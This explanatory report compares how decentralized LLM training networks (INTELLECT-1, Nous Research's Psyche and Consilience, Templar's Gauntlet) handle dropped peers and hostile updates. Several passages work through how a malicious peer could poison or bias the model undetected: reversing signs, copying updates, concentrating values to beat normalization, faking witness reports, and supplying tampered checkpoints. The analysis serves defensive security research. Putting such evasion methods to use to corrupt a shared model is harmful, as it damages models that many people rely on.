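All the peers were on a virtual private network (VPN) set up with Tailscale, a commercial service. This was mainly because Gloo, the library that handled communication between peers, needs every machine to be reachable on a private network. In the launch announcement, Prime Intellect adds that direct connections over the public internet had been slow or unstable with some providers. The VPN also encrypted the traffic, which made it hard for outsiders to read or alter updates in transit, but it did not control what admitted peers sent.

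To detect crashes, a small program on each peer sent a signal, or heartbeat, to a central store every two seconds. If the store received no heartbeat from a peer for six seconds, the software removed that peer from the group. The code's published default in mid-October was ten seconds, so Prime Intellect probably shortened the limit for the run or changed it later. A peer that was about to stop tried to send a final message, the "deathrattle", so that the others would not have to wait.

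The heartbeat program ran separately from training, so a server with a faulty GPU could send heartbeats on time while also sending wrong numbers.

If a peer crashed during the 38 minutes of local training, only that peer lost its work for the round. A crash during the all-reduce was more serious because it broke the ring, so the software excluded the failed peer and repeated the operation with the remaining ones.

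This retry sometimes went wrong because of how each peer stored the model. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU during training, so each of a peer's eight GPUs held one part of it. Each GPU exchanged updates only with the GPUs that held the same part on other peers, so the GPUs formed several separate groups, each with its own record of which peers were present. Using separate groups reduced congestion and allowed several connections at once, but a failure might reach only some of them. One GPU in a server could then be retrying without the failed peer while another was still waiting for a response from it.

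Jaghouar and colleagues say that this could lead to "undefined behavior" and a cascade of mismatched timeouts. They set the time limits by trial and error and call consistent timing across the system an open challenge. They don't say how often the fault occurred or whether it ever damaged the model. In principle, the fault could have produced a model in which one part was an average over 14 peers and another an average over 13.

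Newcomers had to download the current model and optimizer state from a peer already in the run. At 32-bit precision, the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model and the two extra numbers its optimizer stores per parameter take up about 120 gigabytes. Downloading that much data takes about 32 minutes at 500 megabits per second, the speed of the slowest connection in the run.

Prime Intellect's first method let the other peers keep training while a newcomer downloaded the checkpoint. The newcomer skipped the local training steps and entered the next average with a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but newcomers' first steps afterwards caused small spikes in the loss. For most of the run, the company therefore made all peers wait for the download to finish, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The report mentions no comparison of the downloaded copy with those of other peers, so the newcomer had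 to trust whichever peer supplied it.

Gradual changes in the number of peers caused little trouble, but when 4 of 12 peers disappeared together, training became less stable and Prime Intellect decided to restart from a checkpoint. The software could still calculate an average from the remaining eight, but that average represented a third less text and was probably noisier. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say why the four failed or how much work the restart discarded. A power failure at one cloud provider with several servers in the run could have caused the same problem.

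Bandwidth was the other persistent problem. In the first days, fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and a ring is only as fast as its slowest link. The engineers wrote a background program that constantly measured the speed between peers and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

The technical part of the report ends with plans to replace Gloo, and Prime Intellect later released the replacement as PCCL. The company says the system will recover if a peer fails at any moment, even during several simultaneous all-reduces. This strengthens the protection against missing peers but still does not address false updates.

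### What communication and protection cost

Jaghouar and colleagues measured utilization in three settings, with about 38 minutes (2,280 seconds) of computing per round in each. Within the United States, utilization was 2,280 / (2,280 + 103), or 95.7%.

| Location of peers | Median all-reduce time | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
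| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

At launch, Prime Intellect had reported 98% utilization and an all-reduce of less than a minute. That time is plausible at 4 gigabits per second, the speed the engineers designed the software for. In a ring of 14, each peer sends almost twice the size of its 10-gigabyte update, which takes about 37 seconds at that speed. The medians in the table correspond to only about 1.4 gigabits per second within the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

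The worldwide utilization figure may be slightly too high because it uses the median communication time of 469 seconds. Some operations took up to twice as long, and the report elsewhere gives an average of about 10 minutes for worldwide training. Using 10 minutes instead lowers utilization to 79%. The report also says communication took 2–10% of training time, but its table shows 17%.

Almost all of this overhead is normal for training over long distances, and Prime Intellect would have had it even if it had trusted every peer completely. Averaging every 500 steps, as in its earlier tests on smaller models, would have raised worldwide utilization to about 96%, but the company chose 100 steps to be cautious about the model's quality.

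The slowdown from this protection is harder to isolate. The VPN became a bottleneck, especially between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect that a library working over public addresses would be faster, but they don't report how much time the VPN added. Sometimes the VPN was faster than the normal route because Tailscale sent some of the traffic through its own infrastructure. The entire worldwide all-reduce took no more than 17% of the time, so the VPN could not have added more than that, and its real share must have been much smaller.

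The figures in the table cover only communication between peers, so they exclude the pauses for newcomers. A 60-minute pause is longer than a full round, and with 12 peers it leaves 96 GPUs idle. But new peers arrived only every few days. If one joined every three days, the 14 pauses would have taken 7 to 14 hours in total, or about 1% of the 42 days.

Other interruptions seem to have taken considerably more time. Jaghouar and colleagues place training step 74,700 at around 80% of the run, which implies about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. Computing 930 rounds takes less than 25 days, or about 30 with the worldwide all-reduce. This leaves 12 days, and pauses for newcomers explain only a small part of them. The restart after the loss of four peers and the saving of checkpoints, at a minute each, must account for some of the rest. The estimate is rough because the 80% may refer to tokens rather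 than steps, but it suggests that the run spent much more time not training than the utilization figures imply.

None of that time went into verifying updates. If one of the 14 peers had spent each round repeating another's work, as validators do in BTARD, the check would have taken about 7% of the computing power. INTELLECT-1 was better suited to this than sahajBERT had been, because its peers all used H100s and the software's documentation explains how to work out which data files a given peer will read. A peer's work might still have been difficult to reproduce exactly, since Prime Intellect describes GPU operations as typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Those differences could accumulate over 100 steps, so a validator would need to know how far apart two honest peers' results could be.

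## Psyche from 2025: coordination on a blockchain and peers as witnesses

Nous Research faced the same question of honest differences when it designed Psyche, its network for training models over the internet. The company announced Psyche on 27 January 2025, according to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*, and Nous Research's project list dates the release to 14 May. In the design, peers repeat a sample of one another's work. At release, the company had a theoretical model for this but no practical method. The first large run instead relied on an allow list and a system of witnesses to confirm that updates had arrived.

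### What the blockchain records

A blockchain is a public ledger of which many computers keep identical copies. Psyche uses one called Solana. The program that coordinates a training run, called the coordinator, is a smart contract, so its code and current state are stored on that ledger. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator stores a description of the run and the list of participants. It controls when the run moves from one phase to the next, and it supplies the random numbers that determine which peer trains on which text and which act as witnesses.

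Large files stay off the chain. Peers send their updates directly to one another and get the training text from their own disks or from an ordinary server. Some upload checkpoints to Hugging Face and give the coordinator only the web address. Peers connect through Iroh, a networking library that identifies each machine by a public key and encrypts the traffic. A peer that has finished an update announces a hash of the file, which the others use to find and download it. The hash also prevents a peer from sending different versions of its update to different recipients under one announcement.

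This arrangement protects the record of the run, because the participant list does not depend on one company's server and anyone can look up the transactions. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the whole network as "secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain", but that consensus covers only what the contract contains. Solana's computers never receive the updates, so they cannot check whether a peer calculated its update correctly or made it up.

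### One epoch from start to finish

Psyche divides a run into epochs. An epoch here is a fixed number of training steps, for example 500, rather than the usual single pass through the training data. Peers join and leave between epochs.

The coordinator first waits until a minimum number of peers have connected. During the warmup phase that follows, new peers download the model from Hugging Face or from other peers, each of which can supply different layers. If too many peers disconnect during warmup, the coordinator goes back to waiting.

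In the training phase, the coordinator publishes a random seed, and each peer uses it to work out which part of the text to train on. As in BTARD, others can then recompute each peer's update later. Each peer computes its update and shares it with the others, and the witnesses report what they have received. The cycle repeats until the epoch is complete, too few peers remain or not enough witnesses report. Some peers then save the model during the cooldown, and the coordinator returns to waiting for members.

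A newcomer has to trust whoever supplied its copy of the model. Nous Research does not describe peers comparing the uploaded checkpoint with their own weights before newcomers use it. INTELLECT-1 had the same gap.

### What a peer sends

INTELLECT-1 reduced its traffic by averaging only once every 100 steps. Psyche's peers exchange updates at every step but use a family of optimizers called DisTrO to make them very small. DisTrO's basic algorithm is DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), which Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research published with Diederik Kingma.

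In ordinary training, every machine has the same momentum, the running average of past gradients. In DeMo, each peer builds up its own. At each step, the peer applies a discrete cosine transform to it, the operation that JPEG compression uses to turn a picture into a mixture of waves. It picks the k waves with the largest amplitudes and sends their amplitudes and positions to all the others. The recipients reverse the transform and combine the results into an approximate gradient Qₜ, and each changes its weights by

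wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηQₜ

where η is the learning rate. For Psyche, Nous Research added an option to send only the sign of each amplitude, +1 or −1, and found that the model learned just as well. This makes the messages less than a third of the size.

Nous Research presents the sign option only as a way to save bandwidth, but it should also limit one peer's influence. If all the peers in the earlier 14-peer example sent a sign for the same wave, the hostile one would count for only a fourteenth, as with norm clipping. It cannot send −14 because the format carries only signs, provided that the other peers' software rejects anything else. But it can pick waves that few honest peers have chosen, where fewer signs oppose its own. The operator chooses whether to turn the option on for each run, and the company does not say whether it was on for its large runs. With the option off, the amplitudes pass at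 full size, and the company describes no other limit on them.

DisTrO is also useful for defense because each Psyche peer downloads everyone's complete (compressed) update, unlike the peers in INTELLECT-1's ring. Any Psyche peer could compare the updates, drop outliers or test each update on held-out text, as Gauntlet does in other runs. Nous Research instead chose to check updates by comparing them with repeated work.

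### What the witnesses confirm

At each step, random numbers from the coordinator determine which peers serve as witnesses. Each witness keeps track of the updates it has received and sends the coordinator a compact summary called a Bloom filter. A full list of updates would take more space on the blockchain, where the company wanted to minimize activity.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Suppose there are ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions that each turn an update into one of these numbers. Peer A's update gives 1 and 4, and peer B's gives 4 and 7. A witness that has received both sets bits 1, 4 and 7 to 1. To find out whether peer C's update arrived, the coordinator calculates its two numbers, 2 and 7. Bit 2 is still 0, so the witness cannot have recorded that update. Peer D's update gives 1 and 7. Both bits are 1, so the update appears to be in the filter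 even though the witness never received it.

Such false positives are more likely when the summary is small. With three of ten bits changed, a missing update passes by chance about 9% of the time (3/10 × 3/10). With 1,024 bits, seven hash functions and 24 updates, the chance falls to about two in a million, and the filter still takes up only 128 bytes. Nous Research considers the risk acceptable and mentions Merkle trees, which are built from hashes, as a more definitive but less efficient alternative.

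The coordinator needs reports from a minimum number of witnesses, a quorum. If it doesn't get them, LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains, training pauses and the peers save the model until enough of them are back. (LambdaClass is a software company that helped develop Psyche.)

A quorum is good evidence that updates reached other peers on time. Requiring one stops the run when the network splits or many peers miss each other's work, which would otherwise make their copies of the model slowly drift apart. It also catches a peer that registers, takes an assignment and sends nothing.

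The filters Nous Research describes record only whether an update arrived, not whether anyone did the work, although it writes in its list of a peer's tasks that witnesses check the "liveness and correctness" of others. If a peer reverses every sign in its update, sends random numbers or has a faulty memory chip, its file still has a hash and still goes into the filter. Even the evidence of arrival depends on the witnesses' honesty, since a witness can set bits for updates it never received. Random selection makes it harder for colluding peers to fill a quorum, but they would occasionally succeed if they made up a large enough share of the network.

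### The design for rechecking work

Psyche's design gives peers a separate task, which Nous Research calls verifying. A selected peer trains on the same text as another peer, then compares its update with the one the other peer sent. Two other 2025 projects, INTELLECT-2 and IOTA, also repeat part of their contributors' work.

In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research calls exact comparison, the method that BTARD uses, "difficult (but not impossible)" in Psyche. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of an addition can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a large sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time, so even two GPUs of the same type can produce results that differ in the last digits.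 These errors build up over billions of operations.

DisTrO adds further differences because the peers never average their full weights, which leaves each with a slightly different copy of the model. Nous Research considers these differences negligible in practice and argues that two peers with the same text should produce similar updates. But compression can turn a tiny difference into a visible one. If two waves have nearly the same amplitude and only one fits in the top k, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the peer sends.

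The separate momentums seem a more serious difficulty. A peer's update depends on both the text it has just processed and the momentum it has built up from earlier text. A verifier that has processed different text has a different momentum, so it would need to copy the peer's momentum or rebuild it by repeating several earlier steps. The company's article doesn't discuss how a verifier would do either.

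Since exact comparison is impractical, Nous Research proposes three measures of similarity:

- The Jaccard index compares which waves the two peers selected. It divides the number they have in common by the number that either selected. If one peer sends waves 2, 5, 7 and 9 and the other sends 2, 5, 7 and 8, they share three of five, which gives 0.6.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the values.
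- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the values are not the same.

Using more than one measure is sensible because a single measure can miss an attack. Suppose an attacker does the assigned work honestly, then reverses all four signs before sending the update. The Jaccard index is still 1, its maximum, because the selected waves are the same. But the Hamming distance is 4 out of 4, and the Manhattan distance is 8, the largest possible value, since each sign differs by 2.

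Nous Research warns that attackers could fool the Manhattan distance with changes that cancel each other out. This would work if the verifier compared only the two totals, but the usual definition adds up absolute differences, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. The real weakness of all three measures is that they need a threshold. The company says a strict threshold would flag honest peers, while a loose one would allow "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". It planned to test how much honest peers normally differ, and it thinks experiments are also needed to show how far an attacker could move the model by staying just inside the threshold. The article contains no results from such experiments.

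There is no good evidence that rechecking was active in a live run. When Consilience was about to start, Nous Research called a practical implementation "still an open problem". LambdaClass wrote that selected peers "should" recompute others' work and that the similarity measures were "being explored". Neither company gives a sampling rate, a threshold or a penalty for failing a check. Nous Research's later announcements, including the one for Hermes 4.3, do not mention recomputation. The company may have tested it without saying so, but without a stated threshold or penalty, it cannot count as a working defense of the runs that Nous Research has described.

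### Who could join, and who had to leave

Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, from January 2025, describes consumer GPUs working next to data-center ones, and "carefully designed cryptographic incentive mechanisms" that ensure the integrity of the work. But the announcement also says that the first version was a testnet, or trial network, that would admit only providers Nous Research had centrally screened and put on an allow list. Interested providers were to email the company, and permissionless admission would follow "over time".

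*Covenant-72B* confirms this for the first large run, Consilience, which it lists as whitelisted. As with sahajBERT, then, the main protection against a hostile peer was a person's decision about whom to trust. The model's size also kept people out. Nous Research designed Consilience to be trainable on a single server with several data-center GPUs, but at 16 bits per parameter its weights alone take up 80 gigabytes, far more than a gaming PC's graphics card can hold.

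The coordinator removes an approved peer that stops responding once enough other peers have sent it negative health reports, which they do when they don't receive that peer's update. It then stops assigning text to the removed peer, and the remaining peers train on the text that peer left unfinished. If so many peers disappear that the epoch is unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, the coordinator pauses and restarts the epoch.

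In INTELLECT-1, each server sent its own heartbeats and might still have sent them when its connection to the other servers was broken. Psyche instead relies on complaints from the peers that needed the data. However, several colluding peers could report an honest one that had sent everything on time. BTARD discouraged unproven complaints by removing the accuser as well as the accused, but Nous Research describes no comparable penalty in Psyche. The seriousness of this weakness depends on how many reports the coordinator requires, a number Nous Research does not give in its article.

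Neither health reports nor witnesses would lead to the removal of a peer that sends wrong numbers on time. The operator would have to notice the problem and take that peer off the allow list.

### Consilience

In 2024, before releasing Psyche, Nous Research tested DisTrO by training a 15-billion-parameter language model on servers from five providers, including Oracle and Lambda Labs. The run lasted more than 11,000 steps, and the company added servers along the way. In its announcement, the company reports "zero impact from individual node failures", meaning that training continued when a server dropped out. It doesn't say there how many servers failed or mention any test with wrong updates.

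Consilience was to be far larger, with 40 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, 20 times as much as INTELLECT-1 used. Most of the text came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the rest was web pages in other languages and computer code. Training began around Psyche's release in mid-May 2025. The Psyche Foundation's model list on Hugging Face has three Consilience repositories, last updated on 15 May, 1 August and 14 August. This suggests that Nous Research started the run more than once, although the list doesn't include a reason.

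The run ended far short of its target. *Covenant-72B* reports that the checkpoint in the last of these repositories was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. If the peers had trained without a break from 14 May to 14 August, they would have averaged about 150,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the planned 20 trillion tokens would have taken more than four years.

Nous Research explains in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was moving "from provability to performance". Consilience had shown that training at this scale over the internet was possible, and the company now wanted to produce models that people would use. It names no technical fault, attack or shortage of computing power as a reason. The slow pace may have influenced the decision, but the company doesn't say so. *Covenant-72B*, from March 2026, still calls the run "ongoing". But Nous Research had already written about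 it in the past tense, and the Psyche Foundation's list from autumn 2025 shows no update after August.

The unfinished model did poorly on standard tests. The team behind Covenant-72B, a competing project, tested several models under the same conditions:

| Test | Consilience (40B, 1.2T tokens) | INTELLECT-1 (10B, 1T tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 63.7 | 70.3 |
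| PIQA | 76.1 | 77.4 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so 24.2 is no better than guessing. A model with four times as many parameters scored lower on every test, which raises the question of whether something went wrong in training. Faulty or hostile updates could have lowered the scores, but there are more ordinary explanations. Training had stopped at 6% of the planned length. Nous Research had also deliberately avoided text chosen to improve test scores, and had planned no final phase on higher-quality data for the basic version. The model may also have learned less from each token with DisTrO than it would have with INTELLECT-1's method. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations without a second model trained on the same text in one data center, or a record of rechecked updates.

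### Hermes 4.3 and the state of the network

Nous Research next used Psyche for a series of smaller runs called ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, to find the best mixture of training text. By autumn 2025, the Psyche Foundation had published several models of 4 billion parameters whose names refer to different combinations of web text, code, mathematics and PDFs. If a peer in one run had sent slightly wrong updates, their effect on the model could have been mistaken for an effect of the training text.

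Nous Research then used the network for post-training, which adapts an existing model to follow instructions, rather than pretraining from random values. It built Hermes 4.3, a chat model, from ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS-36B. Twenty-four peers in various data centers processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second, or 6,000 each.

Nous Research trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once conventionally on a central cluster, a comparison that Prime Intellect could not afford for INTELLECT-1. The Psyche version scored better on a set of tests, and the company published both models. This makes serious general damage from faulty updates unlikely. The comparison is a less precise test of the network because the central version used a different optimizer, AdamW, and an advantage from DisTrO could have hidden a small loss from bad updates. The scores would probably not reveal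 a backdoor in either model.

The company calls the run "stable throughout" and mentions no outages, faults or attacks. It does not say how many peers dropped out or how it chose the 24. The topic titles on Nous Research's forum don't mention an attack or outage either, but that is weak evidence, since a company could handle an incident privately.

In August 2026, Nous Research still listed Psyche among its products as a distributed training network. It is less clear how much the company was using it. A July copy of the model list in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes Hermes 4.3 as "post-trained entirely on the Psyche network", but the descriptions of the programming and mathematics models above it do not mention Psyche.

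Nous Research's articles on Psyche describe the move from an allow list to permissionless participation as a plan, and none announces that it has happened. In October 2025, a forum user asked about the odds of contributing "in some meaningful way" with a new 5090, a high-end gaming card. The allow list is the network's main protection against hostile peers, so before removing it Nous Research would need a tested threshold for rechecked work and a penalty that a banned peer could not escape by creating a new key.

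### What the design costs in speed

Psyche's peers start each training step while the previous step's updates are still arriving, whereas INTELLECT-1's peers stop training to average their updates. In step 2, for example, a Psyche peer applies the updates from step 0 and computes a new one, while witnesses report on the updates from step 1. Nous Research says that all communication between peers in the Hermes 4.3 run overlapped with training, which made the run about as fast as centralized training, but it published no timings from which to calculate compute utilization.

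The drawback of overlapping is that each update is two steps old when the peers apply it, so it was computed from a slightly outdated model. This did not visibly harm Hermes 4.3. Because of the delay, a verifier that finishes within one step can stop a bad update before it reaches the model. A slower verifier can only have the sender removed afterwards, unless the whole run waits and loses the advantage of overlapping.

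The overlap works only if the updates arrive before the next step ends. Nous Research claims that DisTrO reduces traffic by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A full gradient for 40 billion parameters is 160 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, so a compressed update would be 16 to 160 megabytes. With 24 peers, each has to download 23 updates per step, or roughly 0.4 to 3.7 gigabytes, which takes 3 to 29 seconds on a one-gigabit line. The company points out that updates grow more slowly than the model, so larger models leave more time for communication. But unlike in all-reduce, the download also grows with every additional peer, which could become a problem in a network open to thousands.

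Because membership changes only between epochs, the peers know who belongs to the group for the whole epoch, apart from removals, and an attacker cannot add new identities partway through. But a newcomer has to wait for the next epoch, and everyone else then waits while it downloads the model. At 500 megabits per second, downloading 80 gigabytes takes about 21 minutes. To keep that pause below 5% of the total time, an epoch would have to last almost seven hours. Runs with longer epochs spend less time on pauses, but new machines sit idle for longer. Nous Research also wanted providers to be able to leave on fairly short notice for better-paid work, and longer epochs make it harder for them to do so without interrupting the run.

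Assigning one of the 24 peers in the Hermes 4.3 run to check the others full-time by recomputation would have slowed the run by only about 4%, or 6,000 tokens per second. If that peer had picked a new random target at every step, it would have checked each of the other 23 about once in 23 steps. A peer that cheated at every step would have had roughly a 1% chance of avoiding a check for 100 steps. This calculation assumes that the verifier is honest, can reconstruct the other peer's momentum without much extra work and can tell a false update from an honest one.

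## Gauntlet in 2025: scoring updates from anyone who joins

In Psyche's design, a verifier repeats a peer's work and compares the results. In Gauntlet, the Templar team's system, a validator instead applies a peer's update to its own copy of the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting text. Because the validator doesn't have to reproduce the peer's calculation, rounding differences between GPUs and the peer's accumulated momentum hardly matter.

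Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with contributors nobody had approved. They say this was, to their knowledge, "the first truly permissionless pre-training LLM run".

### Who took part, and how the model turned out

The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets, which are separate markets with their own rules, and Templar operates one of them. To join, a peer registered on the blockchain, created a storage bucket with a cloud provider and published the key for reading it, which let anyone download that peer's updates.

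Templar's model card lists up to 250 registered peers, and Galaxy Research reports nearly 200 GPUs. The run lasted 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues give no dates, but a round took 84 seconds according to *τemplar*, Learn Bittensor's profile of the project. At that pace, the run would take a little over 19 days, not counting interruptions.

The peers trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The team supplied a script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but peers could change it, and each round was long enough for a single H100 to process more. Peers sent only their updates, so nobody knows exactly how much text they used, but the team estimates 100 to 200 billion tokens.

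For comparison, the team trained a similar model conventionally with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The baseline's 15 workers each processed 400,000 tokens per round, for a total of 120 billion tokens. The table also includes a model that the inventors of DeMo had trained on different text.

| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, open run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
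| AdamW baseline | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo, published model | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The open run matched the baseline, so bad updates probably did no serious general damage. It may have been less efficient, though. If the peers used 200 billion tokens, they needed two-thirds more text than the baseline to get the same result.

In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than the baseline's. Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers were processing extra data or adjusting their settings to get an immediate drop in loss. Gauntlet pays peers for that immediate drop, even when other settings would help the model more in the long run.

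The claim that Templar's run was the first probably depends on what counts as a run. *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets* (Kassab and Bloomberg, 2024) lists another Bittensor project, Subnet 38, which registered eight weeks before Templar and was also training a model of about a billion parameters in December 2024. The paper describes Bittensor's subnets as permissionless. Templar's run may still have been the first that anyone finished and documented.

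Registration was open, but according to Learn Bittensor, peers needed H100s and an excellent internet connection, and those running the unmodified script would lose their registration to better competitors.

### From matching gradients to measuring loss

Kassab and Bloomberg describe a version of Templar from before Gauntlet, in which validators computed gradients themselves and ranked peers by how closely the peers' results matched theirs. This is similar to the rechecking in BTARD and Psyche.

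Such a comparison penalizes any departure from the instructions, even an improvement. A peer that trains on twice the assigned text produces a better update, but that update differs from the one the validator computed. Lidin and colleagues wanted to encourage peers to find better hardware, software and settings, so they needed to score how useful an update was.

They also had to keep everyone's copy of the model the same. In an earlier experiment, they let the copies drift apart somewhat. The validators then could not tell whether an update scored badly because it was bad or because the peer had computed it for a slightly different model. In the final system, every peer applies the same combined update at the end of each round:

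θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α Σ wₖΔₖ

Here θ is the model's weights, α is the learning rate, Δₖ is the update from peer k, and wₖ is that peer's share in the result. Most of Gauntlet is used to set those shares and the peers' pay.

### Quick checks

Peers must upload their updates during a short "put window" at the end of the round. The cloud provider's timestamps show whether an update arrived on time. The validator also checks that the update exists and has the correct dimensions and number format. These checks take little compute, so the validator can run them on many peers in each round.

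Another quick check finds peers whose copy of the model is out of date. Each peer sends two of its parameter values from every tensor, and the validator compares these N values with its own:

SyncScore = (1/αN) Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(peer)|

The combined update contains only signs, so every parameter moves up or down by α in each round. If a peer misses four rounds in which each parameter keeps its direction, its values are off by 4α and its score is 4, above the run's limit of 3.

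The score is a rough guide because steps in opposite directions cancel out. If the parameters moved up and down at random, a peer could fall about 15 rounds behind before its score passed 3. A dishonest peer could presumably also copy the values from another peer's public bucket, so this check is mainly useful for catching honest peers with technical trouble.

A peer that fails any quick check loses 25% of μ, a running score explained below. Five failures in a row, which take seven minutes, reduce μ to 24% of its earlier value. The validator always runs these checks on the peers whose updates currently go into the model, so a peer that stops sending updates soon loses its place among them.

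### The effect of one update

The main test takes more computing power. The validator measures the loss L on a random sample of text D, applies the update from peer p to its own copy of the model, and measures again:

LossScore(Δₚ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

A positive score means the update improved the model. The factor β is smaller than the learning rate because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of 15. With larger steps, useful updates often got negative scores and the ranking of peers became erratic.

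Zeno scores updates in nearly the same way, but it scores every update in every round. The Templar validators could score only five peers per round. A peer doing exactly the same thing could get very different scores in consecutive rounds, so a score of 0.010 could be good in one round and poor in the next.

The peers' order within a round was more stable, and peers that had processed more text tended to rank higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the five peers and feeds the order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As in chess, beating other peers raises a peer's rating, and beating highly rated ones raises it more. The resulting rating, LossRating, lets the validator compare peers that it never scored in the same round.

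Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in a simulation with three peers. One followed the standard script, one processed 800,000 tokens per round instead of 400,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The peer that processed more data soon had the highest rating, and the peer with the outdated model had the lowest. The paper does not report a simulation with copied or deliberately harmful updates.

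### Catching copied work

LossScore alone would reward a copied update, and copying was easy because the buckets were public and a peer could download another peer's update before the put window closed.

Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own piece of text in every round. Training on a text lowers the loss on that text slightly more than on others. The validator measures LossScore on the assigned text and on random text, and uses only the sign of the difference to update μ:

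μₚ ← γμₚ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δₚ, assigned) − LossScore(Δₚ, random))

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly μ changes. A peer that trained on its assigned text usually gets +1, so its μ rises above zero. A copier's update comes from someone else's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text or on the random text only by chance, and the +1s and −1s average out to about zero.

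The test shows only that the assigned text had some influence on the update. A copier might pass by training briefly on its assigned text and adding the result to another peer's update, which would take less work than the training it was paid to do. BTARD makes copying harder by having peers publish hashes of their gradients before anyone reveals them. Lidin and colleagues describe no such step in Gauntlet.

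### From scores to selection and pay

The validator multiplies the two running scores:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

The updates of the 15 peers with the highest scores go into the model with a weight of 1/15 each, and all other updates get a weight of zero. Pay is less concentrated. Each peer's share x depends on how far its score s is above the lowest score on the network:

xₚ = (sₚ − s_min)² / Σ (sₖ − s_min)²

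A peer's reward grows with the square of how far its score is above the minimum, so a peer three times as far above it earns nine times as much. The team wanted someone with ten GPUs to combine them into one strong peer rather than register ten weak ones. Squaring makes a Sybil attack less profitable, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to lose money.

Suppose the model's loss is 3.000 on every piece of text, and the validator tests three peers. One of them is harmful and reverses its update after training normally.

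| Peer | Loss on random text after the update | Loss on assigned text after the update | Effect on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.990 | 2.986 | +1 |
| Copier | 2.990 | 2.991 | −1 this time, +1 about as often |
| Harmful | 3.011 | 3.015 | −1 |

The honest peer and the copier each improve the model by 0.010 on random text. On assigned text, the honest peer improves it by 0.014 and the copier by only 0.009. The harmful peer makes the model worse on both, especially on its assigned text, because it undoes what the model would have learned from that text.

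After many rounds, the honest peer might have a μ of 0.8 and a rating of 30, for a score of 24. The copier has the same rating but a μ of 0, so its score is 0. The harmful peer has a μ of −0.8 and a rating of 10, so its score is −8. As long as 15 honest peers have positive scores, neither the copier's updates nor the harmful peer's get into the model.

The payment formula handles the copier less well. The honest peer's score is 32 above the minimum, the copier's is 8 above it, and the harmful peer's is the minimum itself. Squaring these distances gives 1,024, 64 and 0, so the honest peer receives 94% of the pay and the copier 6%. Without the harmful peer, the minimum would be the copier's own score of 0, and the copier would get nothing. A copier could therefore benefit from a harmful peer, or register one itself, unless the live software treated negative scores differently from the published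 formula.

### Limiting a large update

The loss test does not protect the model from an oversized update. In the published algorithm, the validator tests only the signs of an update's values, so multiplying every value by 1,000 leaves the loss score unchanged. Lidin and colleagues write that poorly scaled updates often score badly, but scaling up every value equally cannot lower the score if the validator uses only the signs. They also warn that a single huge update could disrupt the average before the peer's score fell.

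To keep one large update from dominating the average, the peers first divide each compressed update q by its length, ‖q‖, so that all 15 have a length of 1. If 14 honest peers send +1 for some value and the attacker sends −1,000, the attacker's contribution shrinks to −1 and the average is 13/15, or about 0.87. The peers then take the sign of each parameter's combined value, so the result is +1, the same as it would be without the attacker.

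Normalization limits an update's total length but not how the sender spreads that length across the values. Length is the square root of the sum of squares, so an attacker that concentrates its update on 1/196 of the values can make each of them 14 times as large as usual. This can cancel 14 honest peers who all agree, but only in about 0.5% of the model. The final sign operation still limits each parameter's movement to α per round.

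Lidin and colleagues report that normalization greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers and, in a simulation where every peer cooperated, did not slow learning, but they don't publish measurements of either result. Psyche's Consilience run had a different safeguard. According to Galaxy Research, after several spikes in the loss, Nous Research returned to an earlier checkpoint and added a rule that skips any update whose loss or gradient norm is several standard deviations from the mean.

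### How Bittensor combines the scores

A subnet can have several validators, each of which posts its own payment shares to the blockchain. A participant must stake tokens to become a validator. Bittensor combines the validators' scores through a procedure called Yuma consensus, in which a validator's influence depends on how many tokens it has staked.

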